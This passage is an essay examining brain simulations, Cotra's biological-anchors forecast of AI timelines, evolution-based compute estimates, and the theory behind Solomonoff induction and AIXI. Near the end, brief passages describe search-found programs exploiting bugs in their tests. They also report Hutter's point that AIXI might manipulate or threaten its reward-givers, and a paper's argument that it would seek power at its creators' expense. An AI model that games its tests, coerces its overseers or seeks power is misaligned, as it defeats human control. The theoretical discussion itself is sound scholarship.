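A later simulation on K did have a function. Yamazaki and colleagues (2021) modelled the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, using anatomical measurements to set the density of cells and the probability that two would connect. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time and reproduced the neural activity behind a reflex that the cerebellum helps to control, in which the eyes follow a moving scene. That is a respectable result for a model of the cerebellum, but the network had four-fifths as many neurons as a human brain, so neuron count is a poor measure of ability.

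Lu and colleagues (2024) simulated all 86 billion neurons of the human brain on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips companies use to train AI models. Their network had 47.8 trillion synapses, at most half the real number, and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They used brain scans to set the odds of a connection between blocks of tissue three millimetres across, each containing about two million neurons. They then adjusted the model until its activity resembled scans of people looking at pictures, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. They also trained it to predict how people would rate the pictures emotionally, and its predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.66. Because the team had fitted the model to scans, its agreement with them is weak evidence that the wiring inside each block was right.

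Future Timeline (2026) reports that a faster way of building such networks could let JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer (10^18 FLOP/s), simulate 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses, about as many as in the human cortex. In March 2026 a team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany was still preparing the simulation.

### Adding biological detail

Markram's Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, prioritized detail over size. In 2009, Markram told a conference in Oxford that a human brain could be built within ten years. The project's most recent major model, published in 2024, covers part of a rat's cortex. It has 4.2 million neurons, about one twenty-thousandth as many as a human brain, and 14.2 billion synapses.

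Each model neuron has branches and ion channels, pores that let electric charge through the cell membrane. As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, the team placed 60 types of cell at measured densities, put synapses where branches passed close together, and then removed enough synapses to match the densities in real tissue. The model ran on the project's own supercomputer, Blue Brain 5. Its spontaneous activity was comparable to that of living animals, as was its response when the team injected current to imitate a whisker moving. It also reproduced the results of experiments that switch off chosen neurons with light. It was a useful laboratory model of a patch of cortex, but it had no behaviour of its own.

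In 2013 the European Union backed the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme with an expected budget of about a billion euros, whose best-known goal was Markram's larger ambition of simulating a whole human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's management and narrow aims. The project changed its leadership, shifted towards building shared tools, and ended in 2023 without producing the promised simulation.

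The project also led to better software. In EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite*, Markus Diesmann of Jülich credits it with helping to sustain NEST, a brain simulator. NEST is now part of a standard test for comparing computer processors, another case in which brain simulation has been useful for testing computers.

The most impressive combination of size and detail so far is a mouse cortex simulated in 2025 on Fugaku, K's successor. The model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Fugaku has 158,976 nodes, or separate computers, and can perform more than 4 × 10^17 operations per second. Each second of simulated activity took 32 seconds to compute, according to Liarokapis (2025) in *Simulation of How Brain Works*. The animation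 in the Allen Institute's *One of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex at rest, and the researchers' announcement reports no behaviour or learning. The researchers hope to use the model to study how seizures and diseases such as Alzheimer's spread.

| Simulation | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Model neuron | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-size cortex, 2009 | Dawn | about 1 billion | about 10 trillion | point | 100 to 1,000 |
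| Random network, 2013 | K | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | point | 2,400 |
| Human cerebellum, 2021 | K | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | point | 578 |
| Whole human brain, 2024 | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | point | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Fugaku | about 9 million | 26 billion | branching | 32 |

More detailed simulations need much more computation per neuron. Fugaku is about 35 times as fast as K, but the mouse cortex simulated on it has less than a seven-thousandth as many neurons as the cerebellum simulated on K. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, 1,800 times as many as the mouse model. If the computation needed grows in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating a human cortex in real time at this level of detail would take about 2 × 10^22 operations per second. That is an overestimate, because supercomputers rarely run at full speed, but even a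 hundredth of it would be far above the 10^15 that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain's abilities.

### Why size did not bring intelligence

The simulations relied on guesses for most of the wiring. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. It contains about 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked only 104 of them in the first release. Everywhere else, a model of the human brain has to use averages, such as how many synapses a type of cell has and how far its branches reach.

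A simulation built from averages leaves out whatever a particular brain has learned, which probably depends on which neurons connect and how strongly. It could therefore match a brain's size and averages and still not work like one.

A roughly wired network would need the right learning rules to start with little knowledge and develop as a baby's brain does, and neuroscientists know these rules only in part. A common rule strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, but simple versions fail to reproduce how synapses change when neurons fire in rapid bursts. Lasting changes to synapses take hours or days and are hard to measure in living tissue. Most models also leave out the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave.

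The network would also need something to learn from. IBM's synapses could change with activity, but the network had no eyes, limbs or world to explore. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that a brain model has to interact with a real or virtual environment to show meaningful behaviour. Learning would also be slow, because even at 65 times slower than real time, one year of childhood would take 65 years to simulate.

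### What a wiring map adds

Researchers have mapped the fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. They cut it into very thin slices, photographed these with an electron microscope, and used software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then spent 33 person-years correcting the software's mistakes.

Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned this map into a model of more than 127,000 point neurons. They took the connections from the map and used predictions of each neuron's chemical signals to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. They fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, so that strongly stimulating the neurons that taste sugar would drive a motor neuron for the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, at about 80% of its maximum rate. When the team compared the model with experiments, 91% of its 164 predictions about feeding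 and grooming were correct. The model also correctly suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons suppresses feeding.

A single GPU can simulate a nervous system of this size. Researchers learned more about behaviour from Shiu's model, which used crude neurons but measured wiring, than from far larger networks with guessed wiring. This is strong evidence that data matters more than computing power here.

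The fly model has no body, it omits the direct electrical connections between neurons, and its neurons are silent until somebody stimulates them. Its synapses never change, so it can't learn the way a real male fly learns from being rejected by a female. By late 2025 nobody had simulated a whole fly brain with every neuron active at its natural resting level.

Other groups have built realistic virtual fly bodies that walk and fly. But one of the most capable, by Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025), is controlled by an artificial neural network trained to imitate real flies, so its skill is not evidence of what the fly's own wiring can do.

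### Turing's Wager

Without a map, researchers have to work out a brain's program from what the brain does. In 1950 Turing argued that this could be hopeless even for a tiny machine. He had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and, given one sixteen-digit number, returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for a number they hadn't tried, and thought even a thousand years might not be enough. Later writers named the argument Turing's Wager.

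Turing was defending the possibility of thinking machines against critics who said that people can't be machines because nobody can write down the rules they follow. He showed that a machine's rules can be just as hard to find. The same difficulty affects anyone who tunes a brain model to match recordings. Many different settings of the neurons and synapses can produce the same activity, so a good match doesn't prove that the settings are right. Zanichelli and colleagues raise this problem with Blue Brain's results.

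The brain may be easier to predict than Turing's program, in which similar numbers could produce completely unrelated replies. Similar images tend to produce similar activity in the visual cortex, which helps a model generalise to new images. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films, and it could predict how neurons would respond to new films. But the network simulates only one region's responses, and it doesn't reveal the program that produces them.

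Mapping the brain's wiring avoids part of the problem, because researchers examine the brain's internal structure instead of only its responses. Nobody would need to understand the program to make a perfect copy. But the maps are incomplete. Electron microscopes show a synapse's size and position, but very little about the molecules that determine how it behaves.

### What a human emulation would need

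Supporters of emulation reply that these failures come from missing data and do not show that the idea is wrong. Anton Arkhipov, who co-led the Fugaku project, says, "We can run these kinds of brain simulations effectively with enough computing power." He also co-wrote the 2025 report, which describes current models as severely short of data.

The report's figures suggest that existing supercomputers can do the arithmetic for a whole human brain, at least for simple models. The report estimates that each mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, depending on whether it is modeled as a point or as five compartments. If a human neuron needs the same, a whole brain would take about 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. The supercomputer El Capitan can already do more than 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. According to the report, memory and communication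 speed between processors will probably be bigger obstacles than arithmetic, and five compartments may be far too few.

The data would be much harder to get. Imaging a human brain would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel for a decade. Before compression, the images would occupy 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with a world storage capacity of about 16 zettabytes in 2025. Mapping a neuron in a young zebrafish costs roughly $100. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. These costs are falling quickly. One AI system reportedly made checking the maps 84 times faster, and compression methods can shrink the images by a factor of up to 128.

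A map would still need to be combined with knowledge of how the neurons behave. According to the report, recording every neuron in a living human brain will probably never be possible. It proposes learning how structure determines function in small animals, then applying the results to larger brains. Some evidence suggests this could work, since the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength.

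The supporters' reply is therefore reasonable, but "missing data" makes the gap sound simpler than it is. Without knowing which biological details matter, researchers can't say exactly what data to collect. The roundworm *C. elegans* is a good test because it has only 302 neurons, and any laptop could run a simple model of them. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, and models of the worm now reproduce some of its movements. But these models cover only seconds and leave out neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that affect how the worm's neurons behave.

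## How much computation would it take to train or evolve a general intelligence?

Researchers can't yet copy a mind's program from a living brain, so the main alternative is to search for one, either by training a neural network or by simulating evolution. People can estimate the total computation such a search would take, which gives a rough figure for how much computing power the conversion premise requires. Moravec had supported that premise only with examples such as octopuses and shingles.

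### Running a mind and finding one

Training a language model can take far more computation than running it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. Training the model took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for the finished model to produce roughly 900 billion tokens.

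For a human, suppose the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and takes about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, to reach its full powers:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

A machine running at 10^18 FLOP/s could perform 10^24 FLOP in twelve days. That figure covers only the learning a person does while growing up, starting with a human newborn's brain. The machine's builders would also have to find the learning rules and initial wiring that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce. Estimates of the total differ mainly because researchers make different assumptions about how much of that evolution has to be repeated.

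Moravec accepted that the search itself requires resources. In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, he imagined 1,000 AI researchers whose workstations would reach human-level computing power in year 20. If a funder fired all but ten of them and spent the savings on supercomputers, the remaining ten would have that power by year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then.

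### Cotra's anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known attempt to estimate the computation required. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, was forecasting transformative AI (TAI), which is AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. TAI differs from AGI because a system could transform the economy while lacking some human abilities. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a single transformative model with the methods of 2020. She based her estimate on six "biological anchors", each a different guess about which fact of biology is the best guide.

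The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a human brain performs while growing up. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold because machines learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, was trained on 10,000 lifetimes' worth of play. Babies may also be born with some grasp of faces, objects and language.

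She then ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, and lowered the probability of amounts between that and 10^27. AlphaStar cost only about a million dollars to train, so if a little more computation could transform the economy, some company would probably have done it already. This moved the median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

Three of the anchors imagine a neural network somewhat more powerful than the brain. Cotra's formula for them is, in simplified notation:

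training FLOP = F × H × N.

F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the amount of data a human would take in during one second. Cotra set it at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. N is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters, though a little more slowly. She assumed about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

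H is the "effective horizon length", or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once. One that has to learn how to master a new profession might need months or years of experience for each example. Cotra used a short, a medium and a long range, with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year. Her median for the medium range works out at roughly 10^14 examples:

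10^16 × (3 × 10^4 seconds) × 10^14 = 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

The short and long horizon ranges give estimates of 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, so horizon length alone can change the estimate by a factor of ten million. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

The genome anchor keeps the brain-like speed and the long horizon but reduces the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes, which then grew large brains, and engineers might do the same. Cotra was sceptical because, by the same reasoning, a model that could pick up a new video game as quickly as a person should have cost about $2.25 million to train, and nobody had managed to build one.

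The evolution anchor counts the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons.

| Anchor | Median training cost in FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
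| More than any anchor predicts | none given | 10% |

The median of the whole mixture is roughly 10^35 FLOP. At AlphaStar's price of about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that much computation would have cost more than ten thousand times the world's annual output. Hardware that could finish the job in one year could then run about 300 billion copies of the resulting model at human speed. If Cotra is even roughly right, computers will be fast enough to run a mind long before anybody can afford to train or evolve one, and Moravec's T is far too early.

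### From a cost to a date

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford each amount. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), she assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor (a factor of 100 for the lifetime anchor).

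Together these trends multiply what a developer can do by about 2.5 each year, or about ten every two and a half years, until they reach their limits. In the model, the chance that the necessary computation would be affordable was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median year was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Cotra thought the model was probably too optimistic about early dates, because regulation or another obstacle could cause delays, and too pessimistic about late ones, because researchers would have decades to find a more efficient route than scaling up the methods of 2020. When she posted the *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast to about 2040.

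### How the forecast has aged

Cotra's largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress, the part of her forecast she had studied least. Scott Alexander reviews the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), drawing on a 2025 comparison by John Crox. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, but she expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Crox puts the actual figure at 3.0. She had based her estimate mainly on one study of image classifiers, then lowered it because she expected progress on a transformative task to be harder.

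This error and smaller ones in the same direction made a large difference. Alexander reports that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of her model in 2023, expected the product of computation and algorithmic efficiency to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Going from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP to 10^35, about 11.5 orders of magnitude, takes 21 years at 3.6-fold a year and 11 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

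Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the safety organisation Apollo Research, had noticed this weakness earlier. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he thought transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040. He also criticised Cotra for treating the rates of progress as fixed numbers instead of ranges. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast, and it probably would have given more if the rates had varied.

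The anchors themselves are harder to evaluate. Google's PaLM used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, more than the calculation above allows for a human upbringing, but it did not have an adult's abilities. Cotra was therefore right to adjust the upbringing figure upwards. Companies now rarely publish training totals, but if computation grew 3.6-fold a year, the rate Crox gives for computation alone, the largest runs of 2026 would use about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. Because algorithms have also improved, matching those runs with the methods of 2020 would take about 5 × 10^29 FLOP.

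That is fifty times the median for the lifetime anchor and a twentieth of the median for the short-horizon network. This rough arithmetic depends on the growth of the early 2020s having continued, but it suggests that developers have now given the lifetime anchor a fair test and that it was probably too low. The heavily weighted anchors are still untested.

Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor has been ruled out as well. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that they can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and many that take hours, yet they are not AGI. But METR measures how long a task takes a human, while Cotra's horizon measures how much experience a model needs for each training example. Developers train language models largely to predict the next token, which has a very short horizon. If such models can do work that takes people hours, skills learned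 over short horizons seem to carry over to longer ones, which makes the short-horizon anchor more plausible.

It is also too soon to say that Cotra's date was wrong. Alexander says 2050 "no longer seems plausible", but he judges it against other people's forecasts, which have moved earlier. He has shown that one of her inputs was badly wrong and that correcting it gives a date near 2030. Nobody can check whether her model works with the right inputs until transformative AI arrives or the 2030s pass without it.

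### Repeating evolution

The evolution anchor is based on an older and more ambitious argument. Natural selection has no foresight or understanding of brains, yet it produced human intelligence. A computer can also make random changes to a population of programs and keep the ones that do best. So with enough computing power, engineers should be able to produce intelligence without understanding it. If this works, the conversion premise doesn't depend on any new ideas.

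Cotra's estimate of the cost is very simple. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10^16 seconds. She took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode worm, performing 10^4 FLOP/s, with 10^21 of them alive at any time:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* gives upper limits on the computation evolution required of 2 × 10^40 FLOP, from the calories animals consumed, and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, from the energy their brains used. These are close to Cotra's figure, considering how crude both methods are.

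Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had published a much wider range in "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" (2012). They estimated that repeating a billion years of nervous-system evolution in one year would take a machine running at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. The top of their range is so high because it includes the computation needed to simulate neurons in detail.

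Engineers could probably produce general intelligence with less computation than evolution used. Animal populations were as large as their habitats could feed, far larger than an efficient search would need, and an animal with a slightly better brain could still die of bad luck. Cotra estimates that AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than one second of evolution. If machine learning were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar would be only about as capable as the first tiny jellyfish-like animals.

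On the other hand, 10^41 FLOP covers only the nervous systems. Animals evolved in a world with weather, food and predators, and a simulation would need a substitute for them. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra* argues that this would take far more computation than the text or simple video games used to train AI, so people should not treat the anchor as an upper limit. That seems right, at least until somebody shows how crude the simulated world can be.

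Moravec told Hanson that engineers could feasibly repeat evolution's work because it had needed no more than about 10^18 "survival experiments", or individual lives, including failures. This is hard to reconcile with Cotra's estimate that a thousand times as many animals are alive at any one moment. His figure makes sense only if he was counting a narrow line of larger ancestors. He was also relying on human engineers, who had already repeated much of evolution's work, and he attributed their speed to the hundreds of thousands of people working in information technology.

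The most fundamental problem with the argument is that we could not have observed evolution failing to produce human-level intelligence. Suppose only one in a billion planets with animals ever produces it. The inhabitants of that planet would see that evolution had succeeded, just as we do. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is an estimate for one successful run, so if only one run in a billion succeeds, engineers who copied the process should expect to need 10^50 FLOP.

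How much this weakens the argument depends on how we should reason from our own existence, a question Shulman and Bostrom do not settle. Some philosophers hold that we should favour theories that imply more observers, which would make our existence evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Others hold that we should ask only what a typical observer would see if a theory were true, and typical observers would find that intelligence evolved on their planet whether it is common or rare.

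They do look for evidence that the selection effect leaves intact, such as Moravec's octopus. Humans could have evolved even if octopuses and crows had not become clever, so the cleverness of these animals is evidence that evolution can reach that level without extraordinary luck. It is weaker evidence about the step from a crow or an ape to a human, which happened once. That step took only a few million years, around 1% of the time since the first neurons, but it could have been quick and still have depended on luck.

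### A trillion times more compute

Cotra asked how much computation transformative AI needs. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who forecasts AI, asked what people could build with an enormous amount. (An OOM is an order of magnitude.) He imagined a "Compute Fairy" who makes every computer a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match, so that projects that used 10^23 FLOP in our world use 10^35. He then asked whether transformative AI would appear by the end of 2020 if people had no better ideas than they really had.

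He sketched five projects:

- OmegaStar is AlphaStar enlarged to the size of a human brain. It learns 30,000 different video games, reads the internet and talks to billions of people.
- Amp(GPT-7) begins with a language model of 10^17 parameters. Copies of it break tasks into parts, do the parts and combine the results, and an evolutionary search picks the best-organised "bureaucracies" of copies.
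- Crystal Nights breeds creatures in a virtual world. Its budget is a millionth of Cotra's cost for evolution, so Kokotajlo saves computation by starting with large-brained land animals, making big brains cheap to feed and rewarding creatures for solving puzzles.
- Skunkworks uses very detailed simulations to design rockets, molecules and other technology, testing a thousand variations of each design over a thousand generations.
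- Neuromorph simulates a scanned brain and fills in the missing details at random. A simulated year costs about 10^25 FLOP, so the project can try ten billion brains and keep adjusting the rules.

Kokotajlo put the chance that something of this kind would be transformative at 90%, and said he would have put it at 99% if he had ignored other people's opinions. Cotra's median implies about 50%. He considered this the most important disagreement about AI timelines, because raising the probability to 80% would move Cotra's median date from about 2050 to about 2040.

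Neuromorph shows both the attraction and the weakness of his reasoning. With ten billion attempts, one could search for the learning rules that real brain simulations lack. But even a few dozen unknown settings have far more than ten billion possible combinations. The search works only if most near misses are partly intelligent, so that their results can guide it toward better settings.

A later reviewer praised the question for exposing an assumption in forecasts like Cotra's. Estimating how much computation a particular technology would take assumes that the technology would be a sensible use of that computation. Someone with 10^41 FLOP, for example, would not have to use it to simulate nematodes, and might find an easier route to the same result or build something better.

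The reviewer was much less impressed by the five projects, because Kokotajlo describes what goes into them but leaves readers to imagine the results. In the reviewer's view, Skunkworks amounts to the claim that faster computers would help with engineering simulations. The reviewer also calculated that GPT-3's budget was already enough for a small version of Amp, with 10,000 calls per run and about 1,600 generations of 1,600 competitors, and asked why 50,000 generations should be enough if 1,600 are too few.

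Kokotajlo conceded that he could have argued more for the results, and blamed lack of space and a reluctance to publish designs for AGI. He had hoped that critics would pick a project and explain why it would fail. I think the reviewer has the stronger argument, because a very large amount of computation doesn't by itself explain how a project would produce AGI.

### Is biology the wrong guide?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He pointed out that nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently that the brain's consumption is no guide to a computer's. He thought the same was true of computation, which evolution, a growing child and a training run use in such different ways that nobody can take the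 total for evolution or a child and predict when a training run will produce AGI.

He also doubted that algorithmic progress steadily reduces the computation a task needs. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) describes his challenge to Cotra's supporters. If ten years of progress is worth only a factor of 8 to 16, then the techniques of 2006 should be able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with several layers, and their methods probably could not have played Go at that level with any realistic amount of computing power.

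Cotra had allowed for such breakthroughs, but her dates rely on the steady savings, which were also the least accurate part of her forecast. So the Go challenge targeted the right part of her forecast. The comparison with watts is less convincing, because more training often improves a neural network by a fairly predictable amount, whereas more electricity does not make a program any better at its task.

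Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky was attacking assumptions Cotra had not made. He said she had not claimed that people would build AGI by training one gigantic model with the methods of 2020. Because that method is unusually brute-force, the computation it needs is a rough upper limit, and a better idea would bring AGI sooner. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky added that even the most extreme anchors would probably become affordable this century if her trends continued. This is a good defence of the anchors as a limit, though a limit that depends on the evolution anchor has the same problems as that anchor. It does not support 2050 as a best guess, which is how Cotra presented it and how many readers used it.

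Yudkowsky expected AGI before 2050 because he thought either existing methods would produce it sooner than Cotra thought, or people would invent better ones in the meantime. Alexander thinks this reasoning has held up well, although no new paradigm has appeared and progress has come mostly from scaling up and refining the methods Cotra had in mind.

He also reports that removing every anchor except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's date. An error of three orders of magnitude in the target moves the date by seven or eight years at Cotra's assumed rate of growth, or by three years if growth is 10.7-fold a year.

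## What could a machine with unlimited computing power do?

Kokotajlo imagined a fairy making every computer a trillion times faster. A more extreme version of his question supposes that somebody owns a computer with unlimited power. Since the 1960s, researchers have worked out in some detail what the owner could do with it. Their answer includes a design for an intelligent agent, but somebody still has to supply the agent's goal.

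### Program search

The simplest way to use an unlimited computer is to have it run every program up to a chosen length. The owner writes a test, and the machine returns the shortest program that passes. Each program needs a time limit, which can be as long as the owner likes, because some programs never stop and, due to the halting problem, no ordinary computer can identify them all in advance.

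A machine with unlimited computing power could solve a well-defined problem without insight, by trying every candidate solution. It could look for a proof of a conjecture by listing every string of up to a billion symbols and checking whether any of them is a valid proof. It could find the best Go program of a given size by playing all the candidates against each other, without learning from human games.

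The search should prefer short programs because a long one can pass a test by storing the answers. If the test is to sort a million photographs into cats and dogs, a program could store the right label for each photograph, but it would be useless on a new one. Those labels take up about a million bits, so a much shorter program that passes must use some regularity in the pictures. With only ten photographs, the shortest program might well be one that stores the labels. The search should also give some weight to speed, or it may return a program that no real computer could finish running.

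Even with unlimited computing power, people would still have to write the test that identifies the right program. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter (2003) observes that unlimited computing would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature. The rules of chess define the problem completely, but nobody has written down exactly what counts as driving well. To search for a program that can drive, someone would first have to write an accurate simulation of roads, weather and pedestrians. To find an AGI, they would need a test that a human-level mind passes and lesser programs fail. The test would have to run automatically, because no human examiner could interview all the candidates.

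A program can also pass the test without doing what the test's author intended. If a bug in the road simulation lets cars drive through walls, the search will find driving programs that exploit it. Trying every program makes this problem worse, because the search will find every such trick, and a trick is often shorter than the intended solution.

### Solomonoff induction

Keeping only the shortest program wastes information, since several programs may fit what has happened so far and disagree about what comes next. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, proposed a way to use all of them at once, with more weight on the shorter ones:

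M(x) = Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p)).

Here x is the string of bits seen so far, and U is a chosen universal Turing machine, called the "reference machine". The sum (Σ) runs over every program p that makes U print output beginning with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The weight 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance of producing p by flipping a coin for each bit, so M(x) is the chance that U prints output beginning with x when its program is random.

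One predicts the next bit by comparing M(x0) with M(x1), the totals for x followed by 0 and for x followed by 1. Suppose x is 0101010101 and only two programs fit it: a 10-bit program that repeats 01 forever and a 15-bit program that prints x and then only 1s. Their weights are 2^−10 and 2^−15, a ratio of 32 to 1, so the next bit is 0 with probability 32/33, or about 97%. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any string, but most are long and have very little weight.

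The method needs very little data. Suppose the shortest program for some endless sequence is 1,000 bits long. Each wrong guess eliminates programs that hold at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^−1000, the weight of the correct program, so it can halve at most 1,000 times. The method therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence continues. It assumes only that some program generates the sequence or, where chance plays a part, the probabilities behind it.

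M(x) is uncomputable. Calculating it exactly requires identifying every program that eventually prints x, which is as hard as solving the halting problem. An unlimited computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each one's weight when it prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but the machine can never calculate how much is still missing.

### AIXI

Solomonoff's method only predicts. In 2000 Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined it with decision theory to define an agent that also acts, now known as AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the whole agent as one line:

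next action = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{o_t r_t} … max_{a_{t+m}} Σ_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} (r_t + … + r_{t+m}) × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)).

- t is the current step, and m is the number of further steps the agent plans for.
- a, o and r are the action, observation and reward at each step.
- q is a program that could be the agent's environment. The last sum covers every q that, when U runs it with the actions a_1 to a_{t+m} as input, outputs exactly the observations and rewards from step 1 to step t+m. ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
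- max picks the largest value that any action can give, and argmax picks the action that gives it.

The formula is easier to read from right to left. The last sum is Solomonoff's weighting, applied to worlds that respond to actions. The bracket adds up the rewards in one possible future. The alternating sums and maximums average over what the world might do, on the assumption that the agent will choose well at every later step.

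For example, suppose AIXI has two buttons and is planning a single step, and two programs fit its experience. In the first program, 10 bits long, the left button earns a reward of 1 and the right button earns nothing. In the second, 12 bits long, the right button earns 3 and the left earns nothing. The first program is two bits shorter, so it gets four times the weight. The expected reward is therefore 0.8 for the left button and 0.6 for the right, and AIXI presses left. If it receives no reward, the first program no longer fits, and AIXI presses right from then on.

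Hutter calls AIXI "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, gives the claim a more exact meaning. No other agent earns more reward on average across all computable environments, if simpler environments are given more weight. Another agent might do better in a given environment.

Someone has to supply AIXI's rewards, just as someone has to write the test for program search, and AIXI could cheat in the same way. Hutter notes that a sufficiently intelligent agent might raise its rewards by manipulating or threatening the people who give them. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AIXI would probably seek power at its creators' expense no matter what rewards they chose.

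Because AIXI contains Solomonoff's weighting, it is uncomputable too. Running it exactly as Hutter defined it would take a hypercomputer, not just an unlimited computer. An ordinary computer can converge on Solomonoff's predictions by revising its answer for ever. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that it can't do the same for AIXI's actions under the original definition when the agent plans for an infinite future. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, which no finite calculation can confirm. The paper also shows that, with a slightly different definition of value, an ordinary computer can converge on actions that are within any chosen margin of the best.

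### AIXItl

Hutter had already designed a version for ordinary computers, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long that take at most t steps per decision. Each program must output an action together with a claim about how much reward it will earn. To stop programs from boasting, Hutter admits only those with a formal proof that they never overestimate their own reward. The algorithm works as follows:

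1. List every string up to a chosen length and keep those that are valid proofs of this kind.
2. Discard any program longer than l.
3. At each decision, run every remaining program for at most t steps.
4. Take the action from the program that claims the highest reward.

There are about 2^l programs to run, so each decision takes time of order t·2^l. Checking the proofs takes far longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program itself, but the machine does it only once.

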